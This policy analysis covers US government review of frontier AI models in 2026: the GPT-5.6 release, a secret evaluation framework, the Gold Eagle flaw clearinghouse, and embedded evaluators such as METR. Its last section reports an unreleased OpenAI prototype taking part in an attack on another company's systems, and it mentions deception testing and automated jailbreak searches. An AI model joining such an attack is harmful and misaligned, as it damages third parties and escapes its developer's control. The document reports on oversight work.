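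The NSA's position is also a problem because the agency breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. It would get the models most capable of hacking before the companies whose software those models can attack. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make frontier models broadly available to their own staff. The conditions of use that the departments wrote into the framework determine whether the NSA may use a model for spying during the 30 days or only test it.

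Trump gave no role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which had examined the safeguards on Fable 5. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, CAISI had recently announced new testing agreements with developers, but officials made it remove the announcement while the White House worked on the order. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still tested GPT-5.6 for the government that summer, but if the pause held, the public has not seen the results.

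### GPT-5.6 as the first case

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that on 24 June he discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to begin with a few partners that the government had approved. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

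OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on an exploit-building benchmark while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI judged Sol to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. The government had not published a comparable threshold, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had measured a greater danger or were simply more cautious.

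The limited preview began on 26 June, the same day Lutnick approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. Approval would mean that officials could veto OpenAI's choice of partners, rather than just being told the names. This seems more likely, because Axios had described the plan that way the day before the launch, though both articles may rely on the same source.

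CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. On the night of 7 July, the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". But *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself had said it received a green light from government leaders. Both accounts can be true, since the law did not require OpenAI to get permission but OpenAI waited for it anyway.

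| Stage | Order of 2 June | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the model is covered | NSA director, using classified benchmarks due by 1 August | Officials considered it "Mythos-like" before the benchmarks were due |
| Early access for the government | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | OpenAI previewed the model to officials for about a month |
| Choosing the first partners | Developer and government together | About 20 companies, with government approval according to Axios |
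| Release to the public | No approval needed | 9 July, after 13 days of limited preview and a reported green light |

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, who included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not describe them. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends largely on whether the changes closed serious gaps in the safeguards or merely reassured officials.

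OpenAI's testing also suggests how much computing power a thorough government review would need. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, counted in Nvidia A100s (the chip before the H100), on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks. To match that in 30 days, a government team would need 700,000 ÷ (30 × 24), or about 970 A100s, running nonstop. This is a tiny cluster for a frontier developer, but Trump's order provided no new money. Anthropic promised in June to set aside computing power for government tests, so the companies under review may end up supplying the machines.

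### Who approves the partner lists

In July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was taking over decisions about who could use the most powerful models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises the report. Under the reported arrangement, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need explicit government approval for their lists of partners, with officials giving approval through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily.

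The denial does not fully answer the report, because CNBC's sources were talking about who may use a model, while the official denied approving its release. Quartz (2026) was more cautious than The Next Web and described the move CNBC reported as still under way.

The companies' later actions suggest that any takeover was partial. In August OpenAI published its own criteria for admission to Daybreak, and in October Anthropic was still deciding which security teams qualified for its verification programme. However, Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the government over which further partners would get Mythos 5. Officials probably influence who gets the most dangerous models first but have much less say over the thousands of users who follow.

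### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was "complete by the deadline". The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through it with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Gao (*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 2026). People at the meeting discussed holding another event, which made it unclear to Forlini whether the text was final (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

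The White House planned to show the framework only to participating companies, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Trump's order makes the benchmarks secret but leaves open whether to publish the rest. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

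At the meeting, Trump's advisers told the companies that the government would not, for now, ask to test open-weight models, Gao reports, citing two attendees. This gap is strange because nobody can recall published weights, so review before release is worth most for open-weight models, if it is worth having at all. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which back open-weight models, argue that early restrictions on such models would leave the market to a few companies with closed models.

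The White House had also not put any one official in charge of the work, which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick led jointly. European leaders had asked in Evian for a "trusted partners" scheme, but Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner under the framework.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). No report of its publication or amendment has appeared since. It is also hard to tell how officials have applied it. Google let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, but the framework was not ready then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 later that month. The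 public does not know whether the NSA classed either as a covered model, or how long officials had access to each before its release.

At the end of September, the White House added a second voluntary arrangement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed after a roundtable with Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points centre on independent audits and stronger internal controls. The companies' promises are public, unlike the framework, but the pact still leaves the United States with self-regulation.

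### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now licenses new AI models in practice. He says it sets the standard a new model must meet, helps decide who gets the model early, and influences when the public may have it. Congress gave the president no such authority. Conner thinks companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic, so the export controls act as an unspoken threat behind every later request.

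Some writers on the political right reached the same conclusion sooner. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation essay published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, says its writer called the order an involuntary licensing regime as soon as Trump signed it. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted by Gao, calls the result a "soft compliance system" in which a company can't realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

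A Just Security article argues that the word "voluntary" is a real legal limit, and that courts would immediately stop the administration if it tried to require permits without a law behind it. That may be right about a formal permit system, but the article underestimates what officials can do without one. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic worked even though its legal basis was doubtful. For GPT-5.6, officials only made a request, which OpenAI accepted, so a court would have had no order to strike down.

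The timing weakens part of Conner's case. Axios reported that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic lost its models, so the export controls cannot explain why those talks began. They better explain why OpenAI then accepted terms it disliked. Altman announced the preview as "Bad news", and two weeks earlier Anthropic had lost its models for refusing a request to pause.

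Conner's description is fair for June and July 2026. OpenAI held back a finished product until officials were satisfied, and it had good reason to fear what they might do otherwise. But the evidence is one refusal by Anthropic and one acceptance by OpenAI, both before the framework existed. It is harder to say what has happened since August. The comparison with licensing is also generous in one respect, because an ordinary licence comes with published criteria, a decision the applicant can read, and usually a way to appeal.

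### The case for an informal process

The administration presents the order as a way to improve security without slowing the industry. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cyber defence and continued American leadership in AI as aims. In the order itself, Trump promised to work closely with industry to bring the "best and most secure technology" into use rapidly, and rejected "overly burdensome regulation".

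The GPT-5.6 case partly supports this argument. The public waited 13 days for the model, much less time than Congress would have needed to debate a bill. The restriction was also milder than the one on Anthropic, because about 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 while officials examined it. An informal process can change as quickly as the models do, and officials had never had to judge a public product that could build exploits.

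There is also good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign spy agency could learn which attacks worry the government most. But these reasons do not apply to rules about deadlines, confidentiality or who qualifies as a trusted partner. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its plans, and it has not publicly explained why it is withholding them.

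David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the restrictions for the opposite reason from Conner. He wrote on X that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the global AI race by favouring innovation, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, he repeated that other countries would not follow American rules. His argument is strongest against long delays, since thirteen days is unlikely to decide a race, though it might if every new model has to wait and the waits grow longer.

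OpenAI took a position between the two. It accepted the limited preview as the quickest route to a public launch, but did not want this to become "the long-term default", because restricting access kept the best tools from ordinary users, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It asked for a repeatable process. After the launch, Altman said government testing was good provided the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next round to go more smoothly. The first round was fairly quick, and the companies that have seen the framework may understand it by now, but outsiders can't judge whether it is fair.

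### What secrecy would permit

Conner's most serious objection is that a president could abuse such a process. Officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. They could hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's, perhaps one the president's family had invested in. Or they could demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release. Conner offers the first two as hypotheticals, and thinks the third is easy to imagine given the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

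Nothing in the order would prevent these abuses. Officials do not have to name the partners, give reasons for choosing them or hear an appeal from a company they leave out. Other laws and the Constitution still apply, and Judge Lin's ruling in August showed that a court can stop retaliation against an AI company. But Lin had a formal designation and officials' public statements to examine, and a request over the phone leaves much less evidence. A developer that agreed to such a request would rarely want to sue, and a company missing from the partner list might never learn that officials had considered it.

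There is no public evidence that officials have done any of the things Conner describes. The Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic makes them easier to believe, but that dispute was about military contracts. The lack of evidence about partner selection does little to show whether it was fair, because an unpublished process would hide favouritism and fairness alike.

Secrecy does some harm even if every official acts honestly. OpenAI's announcement did not name the roughly 20 companies, and their competitors could not find out why they had to wait. A bank or security company gains something from an extra 13 days with a stronger model, and would gain more from several months. Developers that the White House did not invite on 4 August also could not prepare their models for a review whose rules they had not seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics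 who fear that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

### Proposals to put the process into law

Conner would keep the power but limit it. He accepts that a president may need to act quickly against a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions on both open-weight and closed models, with conditions that apply whichever law the president relies on. The government would have to disclose what it had done, companies could challenge the restriction in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it.

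A court could review an open-ended ban like Lutnick's, but it would seldom finish before a two-week preview ended. Compulsory disclosure would be more useful for a short delay, because officials who know they must soon publish the partner list and their reasons have less room for favouritism from the start.

In the House, members of both parties support the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, told Nolan that such oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But placing oversight in a civilian agency does not guarantee that it can be seen and questioned. CAISI is already part of a civilian department, and officials still told it to stop publishing. The export controls on Anthropic also came from the Commerce Department. A civilian agency would be more open than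 the NSA only if Congress required it to publish its criteria and at least a summary of its findings.

The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs wholly on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". GPT-5.6's release did not meet that standard because neither OpenAI nor the government explained which problems had led to the "many changes". Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria officials use to judge models and the grounds for the action against Anthropic.

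According to Gao, the large developers disagree about what a law should contain. Anthropic wants compulsory testing and independent evaluation, and would let the government block a high-risk model. It opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. OpenAI wants one national standard to replace the states' rules, and hopes that several large states will first pass similar laws that Congress can then adopt. Google proposes an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Anthropic's proposal would give the government the most power, even though the company lost two models to the government in June. It would also replace improvised letters with a procedure.

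The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. The Congressional Research Service lists two older proposals: a 2025 civil rights bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before use, and a draft "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act" with provisions on transparency and security testing. None of the four proposals had replaced the voluntary approach by the end of September, when Duball reported that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

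## Gold Eagle: a shared clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI

Trump's June order also required officials to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could share reports of software flaws that AI models find. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026, twelve days late, and called it Gold Eagle. Its members share what a model finds, but not the model or the chips it runs on.

### More flaws than people can repair

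A model can report a flaw quickly, but people still have to confirm it, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. As a result, maintainers had repaired only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by July, Katie Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for handling such reports.

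If Anthropic's November figures are comparable, the backlog of reported but unfixed flaws roughly tripled in three and a half months, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

Attackers don't have to wait for the clearinghouse. In March, the security company Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

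### Disclosure before Gold Eagle

Security researchers have long practiced coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair, and only then publishes. If the two need help, they can turn to CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC considers stepping in when, for example, a maker has not responded for about two weeks, several makers share the flaw, the damage could be national or worldwide, or the finder wants to stay anonymous.

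The private period is a compromise. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* explains that a public warning without a fix can help attackers more than users. CERT/CC also admits that no formula gets the timing right in every case.

The public part of the system is the CVE catalogue, which gives each disclosed flaw a number, such as CVE-2026-5747 for one in Amazon's Firecracker, so that a hospital, its software supplier and its security company can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The catalogue was struggling before Gold Eagle began. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI tools were flooding it with new entries and drastically lowering the quality of its data. The programme had also come close to shutting down, which alarmed lawmakers.

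Gold Eagle deals mainly with the private period, before most people can look a flaw up.

### Who runs it and who takes part

Trump put the Treasury in charge. It was to work with the national cyber director, the Pentagon, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps civilian agencies and companies defend their systems. The Pentagon takes part through the NSA, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

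One reason for choosing the Treasury is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the Treasury was still a poor choice, because researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA, but have neither with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had given the job before Trump cut its staff.

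The White House did not say at the launch which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, according to The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*. CISA wrote in August that it was helping to run the clearinghouse. The agency probably does most of the daily work, since reports pass through its disclosure programme.

In its announcement, the White House (2026) credited "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" with building the system but named none of them, and no membership list has appeared since. Anthropic had said in June that it would join. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, officials told reporters that they would also use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws.

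### The path of a report

Reports enter through VINCE, a web platform that researchers and software makers have used since 2020 to coordinate repairs. At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone could use it to submit flaws to Gold Eagle. But *Gold Eagle Initiative*, by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, describes the clearinghouse as not yet available for public use. Perhaps anyone can send a report, but only members can use the rest of the system. CISA has since told people with ordinary findings to keep using VINCE, and treats Gold Eagle as an extra channel for large numbers of flaws found by AI.

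Software then removes duplicates and does the first sorting. Reports that meet the requirements of CISA's disclosure programme open a case in VINCE, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks worries about false alarms are a bit outdated. Anthropic's record supports his view, as outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they had reviewed by November. Staffing looks like a bigger problem. Moussouris doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts, and without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. A report could become public while it was still in the queue under Anthropic's 30-day target for the most serious flaws, which applies from January.

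Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first, a White House official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Officials can contribute knowledge that software makers lack about which industries foreign hackers are trying to enter. Anthropic's figures from May also suggest that a flaw's severity is harder to judge than whether it is real. But Moussouris points out that at least two of CISA's four criteria for urgency depend on the organisation using the software. Software makers can use a central ranking to decide which flaw to repair first, but a bank and a hospital may still need to install the same patches in a different order.

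Much less is public about how Gold Eagle will notify organisations of flaws. In July its administrators were still building a way to send out details of flaws without leaking them. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists several points the White House had left open, including how long members would keep a finding confidential and whether a software company in the programme could warn its own customers. Glasswing's partners had been through a dispute over the same issues two months earlier.

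The software's maker still has to write the patch, and nothing in the announcement suggests that officials can force it to. In an ordinary case, the coordinating analyst asks the finder to test the patch where possible and gives users time to install it. The finder and the maker review the public advisory before it appears on CISA's website, according to slides in the Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026).

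The table combines these accounts. The middle rows are partly inference, because the government has not published its rules for sharing.

| Stage | Who knows about the flaw | Who is still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The finder and the platform's staff | The maker, unless the finder has already told it, and all users |
| Checking and ranking | Government and industry engineers, and CERT/CC's analysts | Users, and possibly the maker |
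| Notification | The maker and perhaps some infrastructure operators | Organisations outside the programme |
| Patch release | Anyone who reads the release notes, attackers included | Users whose supplier has not passed on the fix |
| Public advisory | Everyone | Users who cannot install the fix |

On 17 September CISA replaced VINCE with VINCE-NT. Carnegie Mellon had hosted the old platform, but CISA hosts and manages the new one, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026). CISA planned to move open cases to VINCE-NT within weeks and leave old ones on the old platform. The change means that a federal agency, instead of a university, holds the reports of unrepaired flaws. That may make it easier for CISA to act on them, but it could discourage people from reporting flaws if they trusted CERT/CC because it was not part of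 the government.

### When few people can use the finder

Coordinated disclosure developed around many independent researchers, each with a few flaws to report. Anthropic alone has tens of thousands of suspected flaws, and few outsiders can use its strongest models. This concentration makes it easier for Gold Eagle to stop people from scanning the same software twice, which is one of officials' aims. Moussouris says this works only on "the people inside the tent", but if a handful of organisations hold the best tools, a clearinghouse with few participants can cover much of the most capable searching. It covers less each time a developer opens its models to thousands more security professionals, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done.

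Avoiding duplicate scans would not save much computing power, since even Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost little. The larger saving would be in maintainers' time, if they received one checked report instead of five versions of it.

Restricting access to a model also makes software maintainers more dependent on whoever found the flaw. Maintainers can test whether their patch stops the reported attack, but they may not be able to run the same model to look for similar mistakes in nearby code. If they can't, they need the finder to do it or access of their own.

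Restricting access to Mythos also makes it less likely, for a time, that someone else will find an unrepaired flaw. But Anthropic expected its competitors to catch up within a year, and attackers with comparable models could rediscover much of what is now in the queue. A clearinghouse that takes months over each report would use up most of the time the restriction was meant to provide.

### Protecting the reports and the people who send them

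A database of serious, unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to a criminal gang or a foreign spy agency. Moussouris asks why anyone would attack a thousand software projects when one break-in could yield all their flaws. The government's recent security record is also a concern. Moussouris writes that CISA left access keys to its Amazon cloud account in a public code repository for six months. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that an intruder got into systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in late November, and that the CIA and FBI have also had recent breaches. There is no public sign that any of these intruders reached Gold Eagle's reports.

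Anthropic's own list of flaws is an equally attractive target, and copying part of it to the government gives attackers a second place to try. How much they would gain depends on how long flaws stay in the system. If officials forwarded reports within days and software makers fixed the flaws promptly, a thief would find few that could still be exploited.

Companies have their own reasons to withhold reports. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a lawyer's warning that a bank that sends in its vulnerabilities could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The Treasury's role increases this risk because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a Treasury bureau. Gold Eagle most needs reports of flaws that have no fix yet, but Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims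 to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies would hesitate most over these.

The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about threats. In February Congress extended it only until 30 September 2026, and the administration asked for ten more years. An official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), suggests that contracts with the clearinghouse could protect members if the act lapsed or did not fully cover what they share.

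### Whether spies may keep a flaw

The US government also breaks into foreign computers, partly by exploiting software flaws that the makers do not know about. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that some of these flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the makers. Officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Disclosure protects everyone who uses the software, including foreign targets. Secrecy preserves a way into those targets but leaves Americans exposed if someone else discovers the flaw.

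Healey and Daniel argue that this process needs to change because AI is finding so many flaws. There is a good case for disclosing more of them. If one company's model found a flaw, a rival's model probably will too, so keeping it secret is riskier and the secret will not last as long. A spy agency could reply that as software makers fix more flaws, each remaining way in becomes harder to replace.

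The NSA participates in Gold Eagle, and public descriptions of the clearinghouse leave unclear whether the agency may exploit the flaws people report. It would struggle to suppress an outsider's report for long, because the finder could go directly to the software's maker. But it could still use the flaw until a patch came out, and a slow queue would give it more time. Flaws that officials find themselves with Mythos are more worrying, because nobody outside the government would notice if the maker was never told.

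The government could solve most of this problem by promising to tell software makers, by a fixed date, about every flaw in their products that Gold Eagle receives or finds. The NSA could still use the existing process for flaws it discovers elsewhere. Without a promise like this, foreign maintainers have good reason to be wary of the platform.

### Small utilities and foreign maintainers

Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thinks shared findings could help small infrastructure operators and local governments that cannot look for flaws themselves. A town's water company is unlikely to get access to Mythos or know what to do with it, but it could use a short warning that a particular pump controller is unsafe, with instructions for disconnecting the device from the internet if no patch exists. Lorenc calls this kind of advice "a really important role for the government".

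Joining the programme takes more effort. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* advises companies to decide who may report flaws and answer alerts, when to involve lawyers, and how to change their suppliers' contracts. Large banks have staff for this work. A small utility would benefit more from receiving warnings without having to contribute, but it isn't clear that Gold Eagle will allow this.

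Foreign maintainers need reports about flaws in their own code, because users everywhere depend on their fixes. Foreign hospitals and power companies may have to wait for the public advisory, since the White House mentioned only American infrastructure companies as partners. The day after the launch, CISA, the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese cybersecurity bodies published guidance on disclosure for software makers, but it did not announce a role for those countries in Gold Eagle.

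### Private rivals and missing results

Stamos sees "no need for the government to step in here", arguing that the private sector is doing the job well. Three similar efforts started shortly before Gold Eagle. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from companies including Anthropic and Microsoft, Chainguard set up Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. A maintainer might now hear about the same flaw from several of these efforts.

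The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) warns that a state clearinghouse invites regulatory capture and lets officials see more of companies' algorithms and weights. It prefers decentralised disclosure led by the AI industry, with Glasswing as the model. The fear about weights seems overstated, since a company can report a flaw without revealing anything about the model that found it. Glasswing is also an odd example of decentralisation, because one company chose the partners and holds the list of findings. The stronger argument for private coordination is that most finders will go to the software's maker first, whatever the government does. Lorenc expects them to use Gold Eagle only for flaws that need national coordination.

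Outsiders cannot judge whether Gold Eagle has helped, because the agencies have not published how many reports it has handled, how many led to patches or how long they took. Moussouris advised the agencies in July to measure repair rates and times from the start, so they could compare results before and after. Anthropic's backlog has grown since then, which shows that the problem is getting worse, but most of those reports may never have passed through Gold Eagle.

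### What findings can achieve without the model

A finding is easy to share, and the recipient needs no AI chips to use it. In the wolfSSL case, one report led to a fix for devices whose owners had never used Mythos. Access to the findings is nearly as useful as access to the model for fixing a known flaw in widely used software.

But that case did not need a clearinghouse, because Anthropic knew whom to tell and got a quick reply. Gold Eagle can help most when a software maker does not answer, when many products contain the same faulty component, or when operators need advice because they cannot install a patch. CERT/CC already handled many such cases, so adding analysts there might achieve as much as a new programme.

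Members who receive only findings also depend on others to choose which software to examine. If nobody with a strong model examines the software in a regional hospital's scanners, the hospital gets no warning, however well the clearinghouse works. Officials have access to Mythos and could let hospitals and utilities nominate software for it to search. This would give hospitals and utilities some say over how the model is used while Anthropic kept the weights, though somebody would have to pay for the computing time. Mayer Brown also found no answer to how Gold Eagle chooses what to test.

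## Outside evaluators and disclosure laws: who learns of risks inside the laboratories

Gold Eagle can warn a software maker about a flaw without disclosing the other capabilities of the model that found it. The model's developer learns of those capabilities first and knows the most about them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a research prototype that it never intended to release, and the public learned of the prototype only because it took part in an attack on another company's computers. A rule that applies only when a developer releases a model would not have covered this prototype.

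### Models that only their makers use

Developers usually use a new model internally before they sell it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most skilled users of their own models. The internal versions are often more capable than anything on sale and may run with fewer safeguards, especially when developers are testing the limits of what a model can do. Arnold and Llerena also expect outsiders to fall further behind as developers use AI to speed up their own research.

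In October, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, published Toh's (2026) *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*. Toh argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Trump's June order doesn't do this, because a developer's staff can use a model for as long as they like before the company offers it for review.

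Reporting rules can reasonably leave out minor internal versions of a model. A developer could object that most internal versions are unfinished experiments, and that reporting each one would overwhelm officials with detail and put trade secrets at risk. But those concerns don't justify leaving out a model that most of the staff use every day, or one that can break into computers.

Outsiders now mostly depend on developers to disclose risks voluntarily. In August, for example, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls.

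### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers can also let outsiders examine their models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text in which they reason before they answer.

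Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work as an outside evaluator. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give a team of such evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and could report incidents. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions with their reasoning.

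Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details. But Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto over what they publish.

OpenAI says it had arranged outside tests of its models since GPT-4, and that those for GPT-5 covered risks including deception, laboratory biology and hacking. In mid-November 2026 it announced a closer arrangement with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

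| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Who publishes | METR, with no company veto | Each organisation independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow categories of sensitive detail | Confidential information |
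| Delay | None announced | OpenAI can ask for one |
| Other evaluators | SecureBio and Accenture, with less access | None announced in this phase |

The agreed scope may be the most important difference, because an evaluator with a narrow scope may never see some facts. A redaction keeps a fact from the public, but the evaluator has still seen it and can take it into account.

In an earlier investigation in August, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the attack in which its prototype had taken part. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But they had agreed beforehand not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked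 or how well the company had responded, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

METR wants future investigators to have much more access. According to The Decoder, they would be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) flatly denies that METR is independent enough for this work. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some laboratory employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw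 METR's access at any time, while a bank can't remove its supervisor.

METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. In May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Gyges's point about authority is much stronger. California's legislature tried to address it in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the leading developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so an evaluator in California still needs the developer's consent to get access.

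### METR's assessment of faster research at Anthropic

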